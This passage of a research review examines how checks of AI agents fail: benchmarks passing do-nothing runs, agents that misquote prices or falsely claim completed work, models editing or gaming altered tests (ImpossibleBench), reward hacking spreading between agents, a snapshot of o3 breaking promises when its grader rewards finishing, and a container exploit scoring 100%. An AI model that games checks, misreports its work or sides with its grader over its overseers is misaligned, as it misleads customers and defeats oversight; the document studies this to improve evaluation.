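Some details are also debatable. In one run, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, and charged $209 after the customer agreed. Cao and colleagues add that the agent invented the ticket's original price of $131, because the booking showed a payment of $161. But the booking system seems to have used $131 too, since the new fare was $340 and the charge was $209. The main complaint still stands, because the customer had agreed to pay $69.

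In some runs, the simulated customer caused the error by confirming an action and ending the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no turn to do what it had promised. Cao and colleagues attribute four of Mistral's 14 airline errors of this kind to the simulation.

Newer evidence covers only small models. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs from τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark, and found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures include failed runs, so we can't compare them with the shares of corrupt successes. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

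### Which violations would matter?

The stricter reward treats every violation as equally bad. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. An airline or its customers would mind some violations more than others.

For a customer, the worst errors are probably wrong figures and broken promises. Liam Khan had three economy tickets and wanted to fly a day later, in business class, for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral quoted a new total of $1,197 and an extra cost of $474. But $1,197 was the fare for one passenger. All three would have cost $3,591, about $1,900 more than Khan had paid. Khan agreed, but the agent never changed the booking. Because the upgrade was over budget, the correct end state was an unchanged database, so the run got full marks. A real customer could easily have missed the flight, which was still booked for the original day.

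The airline would have more reason to worry about the case of Mei Brown, a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up Brown's profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred Brown to a human agent with a summary that began "Gold member". The human agent might well have trusted the summary and paid compensation that Brown wasn't entitled to.

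Other violations are milder. Kimi had promised to put a $2,580 refund on a travel certificate, as the customer had asked, but the booking system rejected this. Kimi then put the money on a gift card without asking again. It should have asked, but the original payment had come from that gift card, the simulated customer's script allowed a refund to it, and the expected database required one. Kimi made a more serious mistake in the same run by giving the departure time of an 11 p.m. connecting flight as 5 p.m.

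GPT-5's policy violations include unnecessary transfers to human staff, which cost the airline some money but don't mislead anyone. Only two of GPT-5's 37 errors in the airline cases involved wrong data, compared with 27 of Mistral's 95. Weighting violations by harm would therefore probably make GPT-5 look better and widen its lead over Mistral.

### Full marks for doing nothing

An agent that never replied to Sophia Taylor would also have passed, because the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent on all of τ-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o.

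An agent that puts the entire database into its reply does slightly better, passing 40% and 9.6%. The check only searches the reply for the required information, so the extra text doesn't count against the agent.

Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It asks whether an agent needs the ability being measured to solve a task, whether passing the check means that the task succeeded, and whether the benchmark's makers report its flaws. For end-state checks, it has three items:

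- The expected states include every state that a successful run could leave.
- The check covers what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed.
- The expected state is complex enough that an agent can't reach it with trivial changes.

In their assessment, τ-bench met the first two and failed the third. The desktop benchmark OSWorld failed the second, because its checks cover only the parts of the computer the task concerns. For example, an agent told to remove Amazon's cookies would presumably pass if it deleted every cookie in the browser.

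OSWorld's checks could also reject correct work. Many looked for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered the score of the best open-source agent at the time by 28 points on those 46 tasks.

The checklist also recommends reporting the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately. But none of the three items for end-state checks covers how the agent reached the final state, so a benchmark could meet all three and still pass the run in which Mistral made its offer to Taylor.

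### Near misses in τ²-bench

τ²-bench still had the do-nothing problem in November 2026. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a paper mainly about having agents write checks automatically, also audited the existing checks for 146 of its airline and banking tasks.

For each task, they made small changes to the recorded correct actions. Leaving out one step, or shifting one value to a neighbouring one, produced a near miss, which the check should reject. Adding a harmless step, such as an extra lookup, produced an equivalent run, which the check should accept. They ran all of these, plus one that did nothing, and recorded the official verdicts.

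| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The check gave the right verdict on every run | 89 |
| It rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near miss | 33 |
| The database comparison accepted the do-nothing run | 24 |

Of the 146 checks, 57 (39%) couldn't fully separate right runs from wrong ones. Of these, 33 accepted some near misses and caught only 53% of near misses on average. The other 24 were all for airline tasks in which the correct actions change nothing in the database. For 23 of those tasks, the check also required no information in the messages, so the run that did nothing got a full score.

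The audit doesn't measure how much the checks inflate agents' scores, and real agents may seldom make mistakes that look like a single missing step. No check rejected an equivalent run, but those runs differed only by an extra lookup. The audit didn't test whether the checks accept a substantially different way of helping the customer.

One of the banking tasks shows how an end-state check can cover part of the procedure. The agent has to verify the customer's identity and log the verification in the database. Zhang and colleagues removed the logging step from a correct run but kept the part of the conversation where the customer gives a date of birth and an address. The official check rejected the run because the record was missing. This kind of check works for any step that leaves a record, but it doesn't catch an agent that logs the verification correctly and then misstates the card's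 annual fee.

### Contradictory rules and valid routes nobody foresaw

Some τ-bench tasks penalise agents for following the rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks whose expected result violates the airline's policy. One requires a cancellation without any of the qualifying reasons, and another requires a change of destination, which the policy forbids. The check fails an agent that correctly refuses and passes one that gives in. Other tasks contain mistakes such as a passenger's name or date of birth that doesn't match the records. Keren and colleagues mention dozens of invalid tasks, which a revised version called τ-Bench Verified corrects.

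Taylor's task has a less obvious contradiction, which appeared in a GPT-5 run. The agent correctly refused to cancel the ticket, move it to another day or add insurance. It then offered Taylor a new ticket for 22 May at $186, using the price and seats listed in the booking system. The policy allows agents to make new bookings. Taylor, the simulated customer, accepted the offer but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and the run passed.

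If the conversation had lasted one more turn, GPT-5 would presumably have booked the ticket and failed the task. The new booking would have met the task's written criteria, which only prohibit cancelling or changing the old reservation, but it would have failed the database comparison because it changed the database. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in a second case, where a grieving widower had agreed to a $771 booking.

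They still count GPT-5's run as corrupt because the agent had earlier tried to transfer Taylor to a human, which Taylor had already ruled out. But the case also undermines Zhu and colleagues' assessment that τ-bench includes every state a successful run could leave. A helpful agent may find an outcome that the task's author didn't think to list.

### Corrupt success and false success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a similar-sounding failure called false success, in which the agent reports that it has finished the task when the final state shows it hasn't. For example, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund, but the database contains no refund.

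| | The agent follows the rules and tells the truth | The agent breaks a rule or misinforms the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The final state is as expected | Proper success | Corrupt success |
| The final state is wrong | Honest failure | False success, if the agent claims to have finished |

An end-state check distinguishes the top row from the bottom row. It catches false success because the missing refund makes the database differ from the expected one. It can't distinguish between the two columns, so it passes corrupt success.

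The same behavior can fall in either row. Mistral told Khan that the upgrade would go ahead but then did nothing, which counted as a success because the expected end state was an unchanged database. If the task had called for the upgrade, the same conversation would have been a false success.

Advani examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 had failed. False successes made up a little under half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, and about 6% of all runs. The share of a model's failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A program labelled false successes by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in the agent's last message, and its labels agreed with a human reading in 91.5% of 200 cases.

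In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks can also check the system's state, which may make false claims harder to maintain. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, gives a second measurement that doesn't depend on wording, because its agents record success or failure in a database when they finish. Advani looked at failed runs by the two types of agent that sometimes admit failure and found that the agents had recorded success in 75.8% of those runs.

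Language models were poor at spotting false successes. Advani measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of five judges reached 64%, even though some of the tests included the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. GPT-5, which judged the corrupt successes, wasn't one of the five and had a different task, but the result is still a reason to suspect that it also missed some violations.

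False success, where an agent reports completing a task it hasn't completed, is easy to catch in a benchmark because someone has written down what the database should contain at the end. Nobody does this for a real customer's request, so if an airline's agent wrongly says it has issued a refund, the airline may not find out until the customer asks where the money is.

### Does the route matter if the result is right?

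Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that evaluations should study how agents act as well as what they achieve. In one of their invented examples, two customer-service agents both earn a "satisfied" rating. The first asks questions and works out a solution, while the second immediately gives every customer a full refund.

They put the argument in terms of what a score can identify. Let M be the score, and let φ be a property that matters, such as robustness or the agent's strategy. If two agents A and B can have

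M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score doesn't identify the property. A behavioural test adds another measurement, taken from the agent's actions, that differs whenever φ differs. For the customer-service agents, one could vary how difficult the complaints are. An agent that responds to all of them in the same way is probably following a script.

Cherep and colleagues argue that even someone who cares only about results should study an agent's conduct, because it is often the best evidence of what the agent will do in other circumstances. Mistral's run with Taylor supports this. The database was right only because the conversation stopped. With one more turn, the agent would probably have cancelled the ticket, so its offer to do so was a better guide to its future results than its passing score.

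Checking the final state can't be enough, but testers still have to decide which other properties to test. An airline's written policy helps, because testers can use each rule to decide what to look for in the transcript. It helps less with the judgment that good staff use without a rule, such as when to mention a cheaper flight the customer hasn't asked about.

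## What happens when agents are optimised to pass?

Optimising an agent against a check produces more work that passes. Much of the extra work is usually good, but optimisation also favours wrong work that the check accepts. In one training run, passes stayed high while legitimate success fell. It isn't clear yet whether stricter tests would produce better agents, because the few direct comparisons are small and disagree.

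### The case for training on tests

Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to train coding agents, with test results as the score.

Tests are attractive mainly because they scale. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, argues that expert reviewers judge work well but can't grade millions of attempts, while language models can but are easier to fool. When the team had a model grade web pages from their code and screenshots, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code. A test runs the program, so padding doesn't help. A test also rewards any solution that works, including one that no human rater would have thought of. The same kind of reward let Go programs become better than the human players they learned from.

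Some grading errors may be tolerable. Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on test results with random errors added, and that error rates of up to 15% did little damage. If the grader flips 15% of its verdicts at random, a correct program earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15, so training still favours correct programs.

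The errors of a real test suite are systematic rather than random. A weak test that accepts a certain wrong program accepts it every time. That program gets an average reward of 1, the same as a correct one, and more training doesn't average the error away.

### What a proof checker has that tests lack

The best evidence for the optimists comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes the accompanying proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean community certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

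People can trust this result without reading all 17 million lines. The proof covers every case of the theorem, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs someone listed. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so unless the checker has a bug, a model can't get a false theorem past it, however hard the model searches. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. This takes much less time than reading the proof and doesn't require knowing how the proof works.

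A proof checker can reject a correct argument that skips a step. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) consider such rejections the smaller problem, because one can keep trying until a proof passes.

Even here, the win condition is complete only for checking whether the theorem is true. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who separately checked the Riemann proof, also confirmed a 76,000-line version. Both versions pass, but anyone who wants to learn why the hypothesis is true would surely prefer the shorter one.

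A few programming tasks allow checks of this kind. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent writes a program that turns a description of a chip into a circuit of logic gates. For circuits without memory, the check proves that the circuit matches the description on every possible input. This works because the description is exact, unlike almost all GitHub issues.

### Retrying until something passes

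The simplest way to optimise against a check is to keep trying until an attempt passes. Suppose that a share p of attempts is correct, and that the check accepts correct work at a rate t and wrong work at a rate f. Then a share pt of all attempts is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so

correct share of accepted attempts = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so although retrying makes a pass more likely, it doesn't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues show that this limits what retrying can achieve, whatever the compute budget.

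The table shows what happens with 100 tasks when the tests accept 95% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones, as in the example at the start.

| | Agent is right on 60% of attempts | Agent is right on 10% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after one attempt | 57 right, 10 wrong | 9.5 right, 22.5 wrong |
| Accepted after up to ten attempts | 85 right, 15 wrong | 29 right, 69 wrong |
| Correct share of accepted work | 85% | 30% |

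On the hard tasks, ten attempts triple both the number of correct results and the number of wrong results that pass. So retrying does worst on the hard tasks, where people are most tempted to use it.

Real task sets mix easy and hard problems, so solutions that pass only after repeated attempts are especially suspect. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right 87% of the time on the easier 58% of HumanEval's problems and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accepted about a quarter of its wrong solutions. At these rates, 84% of the solutions that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third, because most of the problems left by then are hard. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. When a wrong solution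 was assumed to do ten times as much harm, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models they studied.

Those models are from 2024 or earlier and the problems are small, but the formula applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong code, including when a company builds training data by keeping only the attempts that pass. With the rates in the table, about 70% of the examples kept from the hard tasks would be wrong.

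### How training can make a check less reliable

Unlike retrying, reinforcement learning changes the agent. In GRPO, a common method, the agent attempts each task several times, often eight. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. A wrong attempt that passes gets the same boost as a correct one. If all the attempts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

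Training an agent to pass the tests can raise f, the share of wrong attempts that pass, without any change to the tests, because f is an average over the kinds of wrong attempts the agent makes. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task. Ten are correct and pass, 18 are wrong and pass, and 72 are wrong and fail, so f is 20%. Training then doubles the odds of passing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
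| Correct attempts | 10% | 16% |
| Wrong attempts that pass | 18% | 28% |
| Wrong attempts that fail | 72% | 56% |
| Share of wrong attempts that the tests accept | 20% | 33% |
| Correct share of passing attempts | 36% | 36% |

The agent is right more often than before, but its wrong work is harder to catch, and a pass is no more reliable as a sign that the work is correct.

A pass becomes less trustworthy if some shortcut passes more often than honest work. Suppose honest work passes 30% of the time and a shortcut 90%, and each round of training favours each approach in proportion to how often it passes. An agent that initially took the shortcut in 1% of attempts would take it in 71% after five rounds. Real training is much messier, but the example shows the risk of difficult tasks and unfair tests, which lower the pass rate of honest work and so make shortcuts relatively more rewarding.

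#### A run where the test score was misleading

The Qwen team saw something like this when training a version of its Qwen-Turbo model. It ran the training with and without a monitor, a program that goes through the record of each attempt and lowers the reward for shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
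|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Passes without a flagged shortcut | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Passes with a flagged shortcut | 41.4% | 0.7% |

Anyone looking only at test results would have chosen the wrong model by 12 points. Without the monitor, legitimate success dropped sharply late in training while the model kept passing the tests.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the team used the same monitor to train the model and to score it. Any shortcut the monitor misses counts as legitimate work, and the model may have learned to avoid only the shortcuts the monitor catches. To limit this, reviewing agents searched for new shortcuts after each stretch of training, and the team added what they found to the monitor. Some flagged attempts might also have succeeded without the shortcut.

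Passing visible tests can be misleading in larger projects too. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, then grades the program with hidden tests that combine the features. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of answers to the tests instead.

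### Tests that only wrong code can pass

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent passed a test by exploiting it or made an honest mistake that the test missed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that correct code fails. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The agent is told to follow the written description, not to change the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicts the description, so any pass counts as cheating.

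GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test's expected answer had been altered to contradict the description. In another version, the tests require two different results for the same input, so no honest reading can satisfy both, even one that treats the tests as corrections to the description. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code tailored to them. On short, self-contained problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

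Instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% when prompted to pass all the tests to 1% with the strictest wording. On SWE-bench, giving it a way to hand a faulty task to a person cut cheating from 54% to 9%, though this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. A model's tendency to cheat therefore varies with its instructions and environment, and some cheating probably occurs because agents have no acceptable way to report that a task is impossible.

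#### When agents see each other's accepted work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used ImpossibleBench's short problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in each round as one agent. Vaid preregistered each experiment's design and predictions. Most agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the instructions always forbade cheating.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that were also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The added instruction seems to explain most of the difference. When agents working alone were given it, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

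When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. So agents treat the "accepted" label partly as permission, but they also learn from the cheat how to pass.

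The effect varied a lot between models and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

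These experiments show that a false acceptance can influence later work, even without training, if other agents can read what the check accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The experiments didn't change the models themselves, so they don't show what training does.

### Do models learn to follow the grader?

A model trained on many different checks could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any single shortcut. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves just as it would if it were following the developer's wishes.

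In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model puts its grader's preferences above those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believes those preferences are. They train two copies of a model on separate sets of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double ones, and in the other the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how a model behaves. If both copies then write code in the style their grader supposedly likes, the grader's preference must be outweighing the leadership's.

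To measure the effect, they compare how often the two copies use a given style:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is the rate when the grader prefers that style and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is the rate when their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that later snapshots were just better at absorbing documents.

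They also ran a more serious test than the one involving quotation marks, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
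| Gap by the formula above | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Its honesty in the first case would be poor evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading.

This is one run of one older model. The trend was strong in two of the four main coding evaluations and uncertain in parts of the other two. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work, so a small gap in another model could just mean that the model hadn't learned what the documents said.

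Another comparison links the effect more directly to flawed tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks that they could pass by changing the tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the original versions the same documents about coding style. Siding with the grader changed how often gpt-oss-120b used a particular style by 33 percentage points before Redwood's training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention changing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to change them.

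### Do stronger tests train better agents?

If false acceptances do this much harm, training on stricter tests should produce better models. Chuyifei Zhang tested this on 250 short Python problems. Zhang trained one copy of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on the original tests, about three per problem, and another on about 105 generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

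The model trained on the weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward, but that advantage did not carry over to new problems. When graded on those with the generated tests, the model trained on the stricter tests was ahead by 0.2 points, and Zhang's analysis suggests the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Throughout training, about 15% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training seems to have selected existing errors rather than taught the model new ones, much as in the example where a pass stayed equally trustworthy.

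Two other small models gave similar results. But training lasted only 400 steps, and such small models may not be able to find the shortcuts that larger ones find. Zhang and colleagues, who audited SWE-Gym, cite controlled experiments in which consistent false acceptances made learning stall or collapse.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own comparison, using a 9-billion-parameter model and sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks matched for difficulty. The figures are averages over three runs.

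| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Audited tasks, mostly without unfair tests | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Removing unfair tests improved results by 2.4 and 2.7 points. One of the original tasks had such a test. The issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature but didn't give the wording, while the hidden test required the developer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that happened to reproduce the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording, so training rewarded guessing the sentence rather than fixing the issue.

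Dropping the tasks that the model never solves didn't have the same benefit. Many of those tasks have unfair tests, but they hardly affect training because every attempt fails. Unfair tests do harm in tasks that the model sometimes solves, because there they decide which attempts get the reward.

The extra tests against wrong patches made no detectable difference. They covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. SWE-bench's own tests also accept many of these wrong patches, so they can't show whether the model now writes fewer of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Arctic-SWE* found a benefit from stricter tests on 4,889 tasks whose tests had been too loose, but it trained only one model under each condition.

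None of these studies is conclusive. The comparison with the most repetitions used very small models, and the one with realistic tasks strengthened too few of those tasks. Nobody seems to have trained a large agent for a long time on weak and strong versions of the same tests, and then evaluated the results using maintainer reviews or a separate set of tests.

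## Can the checks be made complete?

Checks can be made much more complete, but no known method makes them fully complete. Experts can write fairer tests, a second agent can find faults that the first one's tests miss, and a proof can cover every possible input. All of these still rely on someone to decide what good work is and to write it down correctly. People can judge finished work without a written definition, but they are too slow to grade everything agents produce.

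### Tests written for the purpose

Many unfair tests are reused tests that a developer wrote for one particular fix. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark from Datacurve, instead uses original tasks with handwritten checks, which are meant to accept any program that meets the task's requirements. Because the tasks are original, the project's history also contains no earlier fix for an agent to copy.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The Decoder reports that after the change, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

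Handwritten checks can still be too lax. In the *Veritas* paper, Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSWE's checks as the strongest they examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches of 106 tasks, and in 36 tasks at least one of the cut-down patches still got full marks. Some of the missing blocks may not have mattered. When they removed single lines instead, a patch still passed in 50 tasks, and in at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Omissions are only one kind of error, so the checks for the other 70 tasks may still accept wrong patches.

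The same audit confirmed faults in the checks for 27 of 82 tasks in another purpose-built benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. In one task, a program has to match transactions to customers. The check compares five totals and ignores who made each transaction, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

The scoring rule can also undo a good check. In the chip-design task from Liu and colleagues, the grader could prove that a circuit was wrong. But full marks required passing only 90% of the cases, so a solution that passed 12 of the 13 designs got full marks even though one circuit was provably wrong.

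Some failures are unrelated to what the tests cover. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted the output as valid. Running the tests on a fresh copy that the agent can't modify would prevent this, and it takes far less work than writing new tests.

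The main drawback of purpose-written checks is the expert time they take. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which is practical for a benchmark of 150 tasks but not for every request a company gives its agents.

### Checks that agents write

Agents could write the checks themselves. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks, but no correct solutions, and asked them to write programs that would judge any attempt. It then ran the programs on 4,993 attempts with known verdicts, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

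With all models in the same harness, GPT-6 Astra did best. Its checks rejected 94.6% of the incorrect attempts but accepted only 67.4% of the correct ones. Every model was better at rejecting incorrect attempts than accepting correct ones. Averaged over the models, the checks accepted 79% of correct attempts on tasks where they only had to examine the agent's tool calls, 40% on coding tasks, and 28% on tasks judged by the agent's interactions or the final state.

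In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, checks that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. Such a check catches every wrong attempt, but it is useless because it also rejects every correct one.

#### Agreement beyond chance

The *Veritas* system generates checks by adding instructions and a library of rules to an ordinary coding agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how well its checks agree with a benchmark's official ones, after excluding official verdicts they had found to be wrong.

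Simple agreement would be misleading. If the official check fails 60 of 100 attempts, a check that rejects everything agrees with it 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two checks each pass 40 of the same 100 attempts and agree on 90. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an attempt 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both would reject it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.79. A check that rejects everything would agree with either of them 60% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 60%.

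Veritas reached 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, using the model GLM-5.2. A check that fails to run counts as a wrong verdict in this measure. With the pass rates in the example, 0.47 would mean agreement on about 75 of 100 attempts.

The best ordinary harness scored 0.73 on τ²-bench, but two runs of the same harness differed by as much as 0.08, so Veritas's lead could be due to chance. Veritas's score also depends on rules that people had already written. The airline and banking rules came from other τ²-bench tasks and the benchmark's policy documents. Without the rule library, kappa fell to 0.47.

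#### Why generated checks are too strict

On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks rejected 97% of runs that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A check usually combines several conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to reject an attempt, whether the attempt is wrong or correct. If a correct attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing each of ten conditions by mistake, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

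Agents add such mistaken conditions when they guess at something the task leaves open. In one τ²-bench task, a customer, Mia Kim, wants a cheap ticket and asks to use the whole free baggage allowance. Claude Code assumed that basic economy includes no free bags and wrote a check requiring zero bags. The check rejected the correct booking because Kim is a silver member and the airline gives silver members one free bag. With Veritas's rule library, Claude Code found the rule and accepted the booking.

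Agents also test their checks poorly. In several cases that Yin and colleagues examined, the agent tried its check only on solutions like the one it had in mind. In others, it submitted the check without ever getting a correct solution to pass. People who write an official check normally have a reference solution that must pass, which rules out a check that rejects everything. This may explain Zhang and colleagues' finding that official checks more often have the opposite fault and accept wrong work.

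An agent can sometimes avoid guessing by testing its work on a made-up problem with a known answer. In one science task, the agent must write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals. An ordinary agent's check only confirmed that the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. Veritas's check altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points and required the program to find each one.

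#### Checks with an old answer stored in them

A company would want to reuse a check whenever the same kind of request comes in. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated checks still work when the underlying data changes. In one task, the agent must assign a garden plot to someone and leave the plot's status unchanged. The model wrote one check when the status was "Active" and hard-coded that value. When the status was "Dormant", the check rejected agents that left it alone and accepted one that wrongly changed it to "Active".

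Such errors were uncommon, affecting 9 of the 172 checks that had been fully correct on the original data. They mattered a lot when a check was used to decide whether an agent's work was ready to deliver. The agent delivered correct work from both of its starting points in 32 of 33 cases where the check made no errors on the test outcomes, but in only 1 of 11 cases where the check had made an error. The checks gave the agent no information about what was wrong, though, and simply asking it to finish the original request produced even more correct deliveries.

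### A second agent

An agent tends to overlook the same problems when it writes tests as when it writes code, so a separate agent might catch what it misses. Sion and April (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Builder?* on three small web services, with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from a written specification and tested it. A second agent, which could not see the first agent's conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more tests.

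Sonnet's programs passed all the hidden tests in every run, so Sion and April had to evaluate the tests on 46 faults planted in correct versions of the services.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, while building | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |
| Sonnet 5.5, in a new conversation | 95.4% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, in a new conversation | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |

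The new conversation helped, but switching to another company's model didn't. This is only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply be worse at writing tests. The improvement also came from only two of the three services, because on the third, the tests in the first two rows detected the same faults.

The extra faults were mostly in details that Sonnet had handled correctly but not tested. For example, a user who resends a payment must not pay twice, even after logging in again. Sonnet's program got this right, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had broken it. The study shows that a second agent can protect correct code against future mistakes, but not that it would find mistakes already in the code. In BOBA-Bench, agents that tried to find existing mistakes were right only slightly more often than chance.

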